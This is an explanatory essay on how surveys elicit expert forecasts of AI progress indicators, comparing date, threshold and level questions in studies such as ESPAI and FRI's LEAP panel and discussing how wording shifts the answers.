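# Eliciting Expert Forecasts of AI Indicator Levels and Rates of Change

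## Dates, thresholds and levels: three ways to ask about the same future

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject to quantify their beliefs about something uncertain. Researchers use it when records are too short or sparse for a statistical forecast, as they are for the future of artificial intelligence. Most surveys in this field ask when a milestone will arrive. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, trace this practice to 1972, when Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London and most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. In a 2012 survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning roughly machines that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person, had a 50% chance of existing.

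Asking for a year makes sense when a change happens on a particular day, or at least within a season, but some changes that people expect from AI can't be dated that way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because firms, governments and cultures need human labour and thought to function. As AI systems take over that labour and thought, the need for people shrinks, and so does their leverage. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to look after its citizens. None of this requires a single transformative advance or a machine seizing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual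 loss of control as a risk without a "single defining event".

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of this scenario, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a sceptic need not grant. Even an expert who accepts the scenario would struggle to date it, because the year she gives for humanity losing its influence depends on the threshold she uses. Kulveit and colleagues list where to set that threshold among the open research questions.

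Experts can, however, forecast indicators, which are quantities measured repeatedly. One is labour's share of US output, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a sustained fall would stand out. Kulveit and colleagues propose several more, most of them still to be developed: AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough gauge of whether citizens can still understand their laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar case for repeated measurement in the armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until commanders have already ceded authority.

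A good indicator makes forecasting much easier. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) give the example of computer chess, which had a rating scale, in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In the first edition of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig extrapolated the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the top human players in 1997. There was no such scale for HLMI.

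### Quantiles, intervals and calibration

An expert forecasting an indicator seldom has one number in mind. Suppose she is forecasting the number of hours, out of every 100 worked in some country, during which people will be using AI tools at the end of 2036. (The numbers here are invented.) Her **cumulative distribution** gives the probability that the outcome will be at or below each value, such as 10% for 30 hours, 50% for 50 hours and 90% for 80 hours. A **quantile** gives the same information in reverse. It is the value that the outcome has a given probability of being at or below, so her 90% quantile is 80 hours. The **median** is the 50% quantile, here 50 hours. An **interval** is the range between two quantiles. She gives a 10% probability to values below 30 hours and 10% to values above 80, so her 80% interval is 30 to 80 hours.

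**Calibration** is a property of many forecasts together. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) uses the statistician Dawid's definition, under which a forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events to which she gives a 30% probability occur. Similarly, her 80% intervals are calibrated if about eight in ten contain the outcome. If the indicator stands at 85 hours in 2036, our expert will have missed once, which on its own proves little because she expected to miss one time in five.

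### Fix two, ask for the third

A forecast of an indicator combines a date, a level and a probability. A surveyor can fix any two and ask for the third.

In a date question, the surveyor fixes the level and the probability and asks for the year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), calls this the fixed-probability framing. Respondents named the year by which an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. In a threshold question, the surveyor fixes the level and the date and asks for the probability. Respondents to the same survey gave the chance that an event would have happened within 10, 25 or 50 years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) uses a typical threshold question, in which respondents give a number between 0% and 100% and are reminded that 0% means the event will never occur. Both forms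 sample points on the same cumulative distribution over time, so they are logically equivalent, but ESPAI's respondents did not treat them as equivalent.

In a level question, the surveyor fixes the date and the probability and asks for the indicator's value. Many questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) take this form.

Besides these three questions, a surveyor can ask how fast the indicator moves, as a yearly growth factor, a doubling time or a speed-up relative to the past. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) gives one projection as both levels and a rate. Under the International Energy Agency's base case, data centres' electricity demand rises from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 by 2030, which is growth of 14.7% a year, or a doubling about every five years. Converting the rate to levels requires a starting value and an assumption about whether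 growth stays steady.

AI-assisted hours stood at 20 in every hundred at the end of 2026. The expert above thinks this figure will rise by the same amount every year, but she is unsure of the amount. Her 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the yearly rise are 1, 3 and 6 hours per hundred, and all her other answers follow from these beliefs.

| Form | What the surveyor fixes | What the surveyor asks for | The expert's answers |
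|---|---|---|---|
| Date question | 50 hours; probabilities of 10%, 50%, 90% | The year by whose end the indicator has reached 50 | 2031, 2036, 2056 |
| Threshold question | 50 hours; the ends of 2031, 2036, 2056 | The probability that it has reached 50 | 10%, 50%, 90% |
| Level question | End of 2036; quantiles of 10%, 50%, 90% | The value of the indicator | 30, 50, 80 hours |
| Rate question | Quantiles of 10%, 50%, 90% | The yearly rise | 1, 3, 6 hours |

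The indicator must rise by 30 hours to reach 50. At 6 hours a year that takes five years, at 3 it takes ten, and at 1 it takes thirty, so the fastest rate in her range gives the earliest date. Her date range extends five years before the median and twenty years after it, while her range of levels for 2036 is wider above the median than below. Although both ranges express the same belief, a reader who saw only the dates might think she was mostly worried about delay, and one who saw only the levels might think the opposite.

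Quantiles also let other people estimate the expert's probabilities for thresholds that nobody asked about. Her quantiles for 2036 show that she gives a 90% chance to 30 hours or more and a 10% chance to 80 or more, and readers can interpolate between them. Her dates for the 50-hour mark aren't enough to work out when she expects 80 hours, unless readers also know that she assumes a steady rise. This matters for a process like gradual disempowerment, where the important threshold may become clear only after experts have given their forecasts.

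### When an indicator can fall back

The conversion between dates and levels in the table works because every path the expert considers goes up and never comes down. Write X(t) for the indicator at date t, c for the threshold, and T for the first date on which X reaches c. Someone who asks date questions wants P(T ≤ t), the probability of a crossing by date t. Someone who asks level questions learns P(X(t) ≥ c), the probability that the indicator stands at or above the threshold on that date. If the indicator never falls, having crossed by t and standing above c at t are the same event, and

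P(T ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ c).

If the indicator can fall, a second term appears:

P(T ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ c) + P(X crossed c before t but stands below c at t).

This extra term is never negative, so reading crossing dates off level forecasts can make crossings look later than the expert believes they are. Suppose she adds an 8% chance that the indicator passes 50 hours in 2034 and then falls back to 45 by the end of 2036 because of a run of accidents or a new law. She takes the 8 points from paths that would otherwise have stayed below 50. Her level forecast for 2036 still gives a 50% chance of 50 hours or more, but her probability of a crossing by that date is now 58%, and her median crossing date moves earlier.

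The probability that an indicator has crossed a threshold by a given date can be much higher than the probability that it is above the threshold on that date. For a quantity with no trend that moves up or down in small random steps, the first probability is twice the second if the threshold is above the starting point, a result called the reflection principle. Few AI indicators move this randomly, but the first reading above a threshold in a small survey may be due to sampling error. Other indicators may actually reverse direction. On the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a page of live forecasts from the online forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast for overall employment in the United States is a rise of 1% for 2027, a fall of 0.5% for 2030 and a fall of 4% for 2035. A question about when employment "will have fallen" would need to say whether a temporary dip counts.

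A temporary dip in human influence should not count as a crossing, at least if the worry is permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds that permanent disempowerment requires both a low value and the lasting absence of any realistic means of restoring it. This gives a third quantity, the probability that the indicator has crossed the threshold for good by date t. It can never exceed the probability of being beyond the threshold at t, which can never exceed the probability of having crossed at least once by then. No one can observe on the day of a crossing that it will last, so experts asked to date a lasting crossing must also judge whether the indicator will ever cross back.

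### An early move to graded levels

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They avoided the usual terms for human-level AI and instead asked what percentage of human tasks AI systems could feasibly perform, defining human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. They began with what was in effect a level question, asking for a single best guess for each date. The median answer was 21.5% for the present, 40% for five years ahead and 60% for ten.

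Respondents then answered date questions about five graded scenarios. For a collection of narrow systems that could together do 50% of human tasks, the median respondent put even odds at ten years. The median was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. For a single broadly capable system, it was 32.5 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. Respondents also gave years for probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the range between them widened as the scenarios became more ambitious, from 5 to 28.5 years for the mildest to 30 to 100 years for the most extreme. The survey also included a rate question about how much AI progress would speed up if every researcher had unlimited computing power, and 51.2% of participants chose a speed-up of 100% or more.

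Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about overlapping things in two forms, so we can compare the answers. The median forecasts were that 40% of tasks would be automatable in five years and 60% in ten, which on a straight line implies half of all tasks after about seven and a half years. When asked for the date directly, the same respondents said ten years. The comparison is crude, since a best guess is not always a median and a median across people need not describe any one of them, but the later date is what one would expect if people place events later when they have to name a year.

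The date questions had another problem. Fifteen of the 164 gave answers beyond 5,000 years for both 99% scenarios, which the researchers read as "never", and five did so even for 50% of tasks. The numerical analysis could not include these answers, and leaving out the people who gave them makes the rest of the group look more confident of arrival than the whole group was. Level questions avoid this problem because someone who thinks machines will never do 99% of human tasks can still say what percentage they will do in 2036.

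### What level questions gain and lose

Level questions capture partial change. If AI-assisted hours reach 48 in every hundred and then stop rising, a survey that asks only about the 50-hour mark misses the increase. Level forecasts can also be scored at every forecast date. If the indicator is at 26 hours at the end of 2031, our expert learns that her 80% interval for that date, 25 to 50, nearly missed on the low side. Her date question tells her only that the indicator hasn't yet passed 50 hours, which she had thought 90% likely.

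A fixed date also has a subtler advantage. Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved on a scheduled day, such as those about election results, with 798 that could resolve early if the event occurred, such as whether a president would dissolve parliament before the end of his term. When forecasters said 25%, the event occurred in 23.2% of the scheduled cases and 17.1% of the open ones. Hoga and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience. Metaculus awards points when the outcome is known, so in the open cases forecasters may be rewarded early for a "yes" but must wait until the deadline for a "no". A forecaster who prefers early rewards therefore does best by overstating the chance of "yes". In their formula, if an event has a 50% chance overall, 20 percentage points of which fall in the early period, and an early reward is worth 1.5 times as much as a late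 one, the best forecast to report is about 55%.

The difference remained after reweighting by topic and when comparing forecasts by the same person. It may still partly reflect a general tendency to overestimate the chance of upheaval, since open questions are often about upheavals. On either explanation, "Will the indicator stand at 50 or more on 31 December 2036?" is a safer question than "Will it reach 50 before 2037?" Level questions are also safer, because they resolve on the same day whatever the outcome.

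Threshold questions are still useful when someone has already tied a decision to a threshold. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that policymakers should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems come to automate more than 50% of AI research. A planner who has adopted that trigger wants to know how likely it is to be met.

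The main drawback of level questions is that the answers depend on the chosen measure. *The Agentic Economy* calculates that AI adoption by firms grew by 26.95% a year on European Union figures and by 52.38% a year on figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An expert could forecast one series well and the other badly. The 2018 survey had a harder problem because nobody measures the percentage of tasks that AI could feasibly do. Even the median of 21.5% for the present was an opinion, and answers covered the entire possible range. The forecasts for five and ten years ahead could not be scored against later data.

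Date questions have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Sarma and colleagues call the arrival of human-level AI "not a cleanly resolvable question" and note that forecasting platforms have to narrow it to concrete criteria, which probably makes their dates earlier. They also separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment and its effects on society. An indicator of one may move decades before an indicator of another, as happened when American factories adopted electricity. A level question at least makes the choice of indicator explicit.

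Some of the most familiar indicators could improve even as gradual disempowerment gets worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path on which output grows quickly and people live well on capital income or public transfers while their role in economic decisions shrinks. Because GDP forecasts would make this path look like a success, Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of output counted separately from both labour and capital.

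## How wording changes the answers in surveys of AI researchers

A date question and a threshold question sample the same curve, so a large group of experts should produce roughly the same curve whichever they answer. ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to one of the two formats, which allows a direct check. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the October 2023 round. The survey went to researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those with working addresses.

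Half of the respondents answered date questions, estimating when each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half answered threshold questions, estimating the probability that each milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period was 40 years, because Grace and colleagues kept a mistake from an earlier round so that the rounds would stay comparable. Each respondent saw only one format, which avoided confusion but gave them no chance to reconcile their answers across formats.

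ESPAI sets a higher bar for HLMI than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To estimate when HLMI would have a 50% chance of having arrived, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 17 years in the date group and 34 years in the threshold group. The published forecast of 2047 weights the two groups equally, so it falls between their separate forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057.

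For HLMI, the 17-year gap between the formats is wider than the gap between survey rounds or between regions. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had switched formats between rounds, the switch alone would have moved the forecast more than a year's change in opinion did. But it used both formats each time, and even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, so opinion did change whichever format one prefers.

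### The raw answers

Curve fitting and averaging could in principle have created the gap between the formats. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the answers before any such processing, both for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The medians of those answers follow.

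| Milestone | Date format: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Threshold format: probability within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20, 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70, 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For HLMI at 20 years, the median answer was 50% in the date group and 30% in the threshold group. The threshold group's median answers reached 10% at ten years and 50% at forty, compared with five and twenty in the date group, so the doubling in the fitted curves is already present in the raw data.

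A straight line between the date group's medians gives a comparison at the other two horizons. The line is at about 23% at ten years, compared with the threshold group's 10%, and about 77% at forty years, compared with 50%. The comparison is rough because the median respondent may differ from one question to the next.

For FAOL, the formats agree better over the near term, mostly because both groups thought it was remote. The date group's median reached 10% only at 40 years, which is compatible with the threshold group's 2% at 20 years. At 50 years, the straight line gives 23% for the date group, while the threshold group's median was 10%. The threshold question stopped at 50 years, so any 50% year for that group is an extrapolation from answers that mostly lay far below 50%.

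Question format shifts the median answer, but answers within each format also vary widely. In the date group, the central 70% of answers for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50. In the threshold group, the central 70% of probabilities for HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. The formats differed more for a nearer milestone, machines that can do the work of a retail salesperson. The median threshold respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the date group chose 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance.

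Means are not useful for the date format because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL is therefore about a million years, and a single "never" among a hundred respondents would be enough to produce that figure.

### Why the threshold answers come out later

One possible explanation is the list of years in the threshold format. A respondent who reads 10, 20 and 50 years may take them as the range of sensible forecasts and spread her probabilities across it. That would move her forecast later for a milestone she had expected in five years and earlier for one she had expected in seventy. The median member of the date group expected FAOL in seventy years, later than any year listed, so this effect should have led the threshold group to give it higher probabilities than the date group did,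 but the threshold group gave lower ones. Respondents also didn't fill in a standard pattern, since their answers were 10%, 30% and 50% for HLMI and 0%, 2% and 10% for FAOL.

People who are unsure often answer close to 50%, which would lower high probabilities and raise low ones. This fits the answers for HLMI at 40 years, where 77% in one format corresponds to 50% in the other. It does not fit the answers for HLMI at ten years, where the threshold answer is 10% rather than 23% and so further from 50%, or those for FAOL at 50 years, which differ in the same way.

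Rounding could matter too, since respondents can write 0% or 100% in the threshold format but not in the date format, where the survey supplies the probabilities. At least 15% of respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and more than a quarter gave a 100% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2073. Rounding down to 0% makes milestones look later, and rounding up to 100% makes them look earlier. Yet the threshold answers for retail salespeople were still later than the date answers, even though rounding up was common. Rounding also can't move the HLMI medians much, because a median of 30% stays the same whether the people below it write 1% or 0%.

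Some respondents misread the threshold question, which asks for the probability that an event will have happened by each of several dates. Grace and colleagues found 196 participants, about 7% of the sample, whose probabilities fell as the date moved further out, which is impossible. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, apparently because they were dividing the probability among separate periods. Someone who made this mistake but gave rising numbers would pass the check. If she wrote 10%, 30% and 60% for separate periods, she would believe that the event had a 40% chance of happening by the second date and was certain by the third. The analysis would record 30% and 60%, making her look much more sceptical than she is. This error could help explain the difference between wordings, but it is probably not common enough to move a median by 20 percentage points, given how few cases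 the check caught.

On the rough comparison above, the threshold group gave lower probabilities for HLMI at every horizon, by 13 points at ten years, 20 at twenty years and 27 at forty. A plausible source of this gap is the date question, which asks how many years must pass before HLMI is 90% likely and so assumes that it eventually will be. A researcher who sees a 30% chance that machines will never do everything cannot answer accurately with a number, so she must type "never" or set her doubt aside. In the threshold format, she can keep her probabilities at or below 70%. Such doubts would widen the gap as the probabilities rise, as it does in the data, but they are a poor explanation of why the groups already differ by a factor of two at the 10% mark. Giving a random part of the sample a date question with a visible "never" option would show how much of the gap these doubts account for.

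In the 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the years respondents named for automation were later than their own estimates of levels implied. In ESPAI, respondents forecast automation earlier when they named a year than when they gave a probability. Asking for a year can therefore make forecasts earlier or later, depending on the question it replaces.

### Which format is more accurate?

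Grace and colleagues write that they weight the formats equally because they do not know which is more accurate. Outcomes could show this. Besides HLMI and FAOL, the respondents forecast narrow tasks such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, and 32 of these tasks appeared in nearly identical wording in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. A scorer could add up the probabilities that each format gave to the 32 tasks by some date and compare the totals with the number of tasks that machines could do by then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the date answers implied 20 tasks by the end of 2026 and the threshold answers implied 14. If machines could do 19 of the tasks by then, the result would favour the date format.

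These forecasts are hard to score for three reasons. First, threshold questions start at ten years, so the earliest fixed date in the 2016 round fell in 2026. Scoring a forecast for any earlier date depends on the shape of the fitted curve below the first answer. Second, a task counts as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory chooses to. A task that nobody has attempted therefore has no observable outcome, and two careful scorers may disagree about it. Third, the tasks don't succeed or fail independently. A few years of rapid progress in language models can make a dozen of them feasible together, so 32 tasks provide much less evidence than 32 independent trials.

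Revisions to the forecasts offer weaker evidence. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026), AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and had 1,580 respondents after removing people invited by mistake. The combined 50% year for HLMI had moved to 2042, two years from the date group's 2023 forecast and 15 years from the threshold group's. Forecasters with no systematic error should revise in both directions about equally, so a forecast that keeps moving earlier suggests that its previous versions were too late.

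This inference is modest because a revised forecast reflects opinion, which can overshoot. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast year for HLMI hardly moved, while the year for FAOL moved later. Among the 32 narrow tasks, forecasts for 21 moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and those for 11 moved later. Portfolio gives only figures combined across formats for the 2024 round, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the formats persisted after appearing in three rounds. The present evidence slightly favors the date format for HLMI but isn't strong enough to justify dropping the threshold format.

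### Every task, every occupation

Asking about tasks rather than occupations changes the answers in ESPAI more than the question format does. HLMI concerns tasks and FAOL concerns occupations, which on most accounts are bundles of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or shortly after it if combining the tasks takes extra work. In every round, respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI.

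| Round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap appears in the raw 2023 medians for both question formats, so curve fitting did not create it. The medians were 20 and 70 years for date respondents, and a 30% and a 2% chance within twenty years for threshold respondents.

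Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as an example of how strongly framing affects expert surveys, but they misdefine HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their definition resembles the one in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The gap is puzzling only because ESPAI's two definitions are so close. It would be much less surprising under Sarma and colleagues' definition, because doing most professions at a typical level is far easier than doing all occupations better and more cheaply.

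Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possible causes. The first is that only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers who expect a war or a collapse might therefore have given lower probabilities for FAOL alone. For a rough test using the raw medians, suppose that a disruption would stop automation completely and that it is unrelated to how fast AI would otherwise progress. To turn a 30% chance of HLMI within twenty years into a 2% chance of FAOL, respondents would have to think such a disruption about 93% likely in that period. If a disruption would only slow automation, even certainty that one would occur might not be enough. Few AI researchers can have thought disruption that likely, so the instruction explains at most a small part of the gap.

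Question order is a better candidate for explaining the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines would be able to do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will find "all occupations" a demanding standard. Someone answering the HLMI question has to think of hard cases herself, and may picture an impressive general-purpose machine without checking it against particular kinds of work. Asking a random half of respondents the FAOL question before the occupation questions would measure the effect.

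Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations that respondents named as likely to be automated last are some evidence against this. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39. Healthcare practitioners include surgeons and nurses, who work with their hands, but none of the top five categories covers manual trades.

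Another possibility is that respondents considered adoption when they read about occupations, although both definitions told them to consider only feasibility. Jobs involve employers, licences, customers and unions, and it is hard to imagine a job disappearing without imagining changes to all of these. A task is easier to consider in isolation. The FAOL answers may therefore reflect expectations about how AI will spread through work more than the HLMI answers do. Grace and colleagues say that their own testing of the questions made this kind of misreading seem possible, but whether it happened remains untested.

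The size of the gap is also partly due to how experts disagree about FAOL. Adamczewski found that the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The average of two such clusters rises very slowly, because it rises only as individual experts' probabilities move from the low cluster to the high one. Where the averaged curve is almost flat, a small change in opinion moves its 50% year a long way. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the averaged curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843. In 2023, the gap between HLMI and FAOL was 69 years at the 50% mark but ten years (2027 against 2037) at the 10% mark, which both curves pass while they are still fairly steep.

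Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as framings of one question and pooling the answers, which gives a median of 2073 with his preferred averaging. He argues that readers will remember a single headline figure anyway, and that offering two lets them pick the one they like. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a year for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI year, and one gave both. He also notes that earlier analyses were inconsistent, because they kept tasks and occupations apart but merged the date and threshold formats, which differ by less.

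If wording moves the answers this far, the experts may have no settled opinion for the average to estimate. Adamczewski partly grants this objection, but replies that an average over imperfect versions of a question is still more useful than no average. His reply is convincing for the two formats, which ask for points on the same curve, but less convincing for tasks and occupations. If the answers about occupations are partly forecasts of adoption, 2073 blends the dates of two different events, and a reader who needs either date would do better with the separate figures and a note on why they differ.

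### A narrower event with a higher probability

Some answers in ESPAI contradict each other. In the 2023 round, 1,321 respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Another 661 gave the probability that people's inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because inability to control AI is one way for AI advances to cause that outcome.

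Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. Adding a cause to a story can make it more believable while making it less probable. This complicates forecasts of gradual loss of influence. Respondents may assign a higher probability to a detailed description of how people lose their leverage than to the outcome alone, merely because the description includes a mechanism.

Grace and colleagues also made a wording change that had no detectable effect on answers. When they asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave some respondents a definition with one extra example, work on measuring and reducing bias in AI models.

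### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced the first results from its expert panel in *Introducing LEAP*. The panel considered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days and weeks. According to the announcement, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

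Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where FRI had also posted the results, made two complaints, one of them about anchoring. The panellists divided their answers among three scenarios written by FRI instead of describing the future in their own terms, and those scenarios suggest what range of progress is reasonable. A panellist who expects AI to stall has to put that view under "slow progress", whatever that scenario describes. FRI reduces the problem by asking which scenario is the best match, not which is correct, so the slow scenario can cover every outcome below it. The labels may still pull people towards the middle option.

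Examples can strongly affect answers. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates had seen the odds of other rare events. Tiny probabilities are unusually easy to shift, and AI researchers are more used to numbers, so an effect that large is unlikely in surveys of them. LEAP could measure how much its own scenarios affect answers by showing some panellists a fourth scenario with less progress than the slowest of the three.

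The other complaint was more basic, and the pseudonymous writer titotal published a full analysis of it. FRI had asked the panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, not how probable each scenario was. Forecasters use this method, called intersubjective resolution, when no official statistic can decide a question. They predict how a group of judges will later decide it.

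The share of a panel that an expert expects to call AI progress rapid generally differs from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Let P(w) be the probability she gives to each possible state of AI in 2030, and s(w) the share of the panel that would call that state rapid. Her expected share is the sum of P(w) × s(w) over all states. If she is sure the panel will be unanimous, s(w) is always 0 or 1, and the sum equals her probability that the panel will call progress rapid. If she is instead sure that AI in 2030 will be impressive but patchy, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, her expected share is 23%, even though she gives no chance to a state that most panellists would call rapid.

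The number is ambiguous even for an expert who expects the panel to be unanimous. If she thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that no one will, her mean forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 23%, but her median forecast is 0%. She would have written 0% if she was giving the most likely figure and 23% if she was averaging over possible outcomes.

FRI accepted the correction and reworded both the report and the forum post to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say that the rapid scenario most closely matches the state of AI. In the terms used here, this answers a level question, with each expert giving a single value, without a range, for a share of the panel at the end of 2030. Readers learn less from it about the chance of rapid progress than they seemed to from the original sentence, but FRI can score it by putting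 the same three descriptions to the panel at the end of 2030 and counting the answers.

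## Building a level question: indicator, baseline, dates and quantiles

The scenario question was unusual for LEAP because a future vote of the panel will decide its outcome. For most indicators, FRI plans to use outside data. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRI builds these questions. By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

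Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. The questions fall into five categories:

- inputs, such as investment and electricity
- capabilities, such as scores on difficult tests
- adoption, meaning how widely and intensively people use AI
- impacts, such as accidents or lost jobs
- scenarios, which bundle several outcomes together

Some questions ask for the probability of an event and others for a single best estimate. For a quantity that can take many values, FRI usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

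### Choosing an indicator and a source

The third survey included a question about the share of work hours in the United States during which people use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The share of people who have ever used such tools would be easier to measure, but it can approach 100% even if most people use them lightly. In background material for a question about schools, FRI cited a survey in which 75% of pupils worldwide had used AI tools at some point. That figure does not measure how many lesson hours involve AI.

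After choosing an indicator, the surveyor has to say whose measurement will count. FRI asked what percentage of hours a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis would report as "assisted by generative AI" at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The study uses workers' own reports in a national survey, so the experts were forecasting a published estimate. FRI also gave them the rule for settling the question:

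1. FRI will use a future edition of the St. Louis study if there is one.
2. Otherwise it will choose a comparable study, preferably a national survey that measures hours.
3. If the study gives a range, FRI will take the average of the two ends.
4. If no acceptable study exists, the panellists will estimate the current value themselves, which forecasters call a nowcast.

The third step matters because, without a rule for handling ranges, two honest scorers could reach opposite verdicts on the same forecast. The edition of the study that panellists saw put the share of AI-assisted hours between 1.3% and 5.4%, so the top of the range was about four times the bottom. The median expert's 25% and 75% quantiles for 2030 were 9% and 28%, a ratio of about three. In relative terms, the study's range for the present was wider than the median expert's range for 2030.

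The rule doesn't specify how close to 31 December the study's interviews must take place. If the share is growing by 40% a year, a survey done in August will find a share about 11% lower than one done at the end of December. The surveyor can fix this by naming the survey month or by accepting whichever survey falls nearest the date. She should also specify whether the first published figure or the latest revision counts, since this study has already been revised.

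### When no statistic exists

Nobody publishes official figures for the share of US electricity that AI uses. FRI estimated it at 1.0% for 2024 and told panellists how it reached that number. Because it is hard to know what each server in a data centre is doing, the question covers the electricity used by servers specialised for AI, whatever they run. FRI will look for credible reports from bodies such as the US Energy Information Administration, and if there are none, it will consult at least three experts in estimating AI's energy use.

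FRI also asked what share of revenue from newly approved drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI. Companies do not fully disclose their research methods, so FRI staff will read the companies' accounts of how each drug was found and look for a "significant use" of AI. If they are unsure, at least five outside specialists will vote. A quarter of the panel expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of this revenue in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Some of that disagreement may be about what counts as significant use, which forecasters in 2025 had to guess.

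FRI could have asked a few panellists to classify a dozen existing drugs before using the question. If they disagreed often, the definition would have needed more work. A trial like this might also have saved a question about the share of school teaching time when pupils use AI tutoring or teaching tools. FRI vetted that question and gave it to the panel, but had to exclude the answers because forecasters interpreted it in opposing ways.

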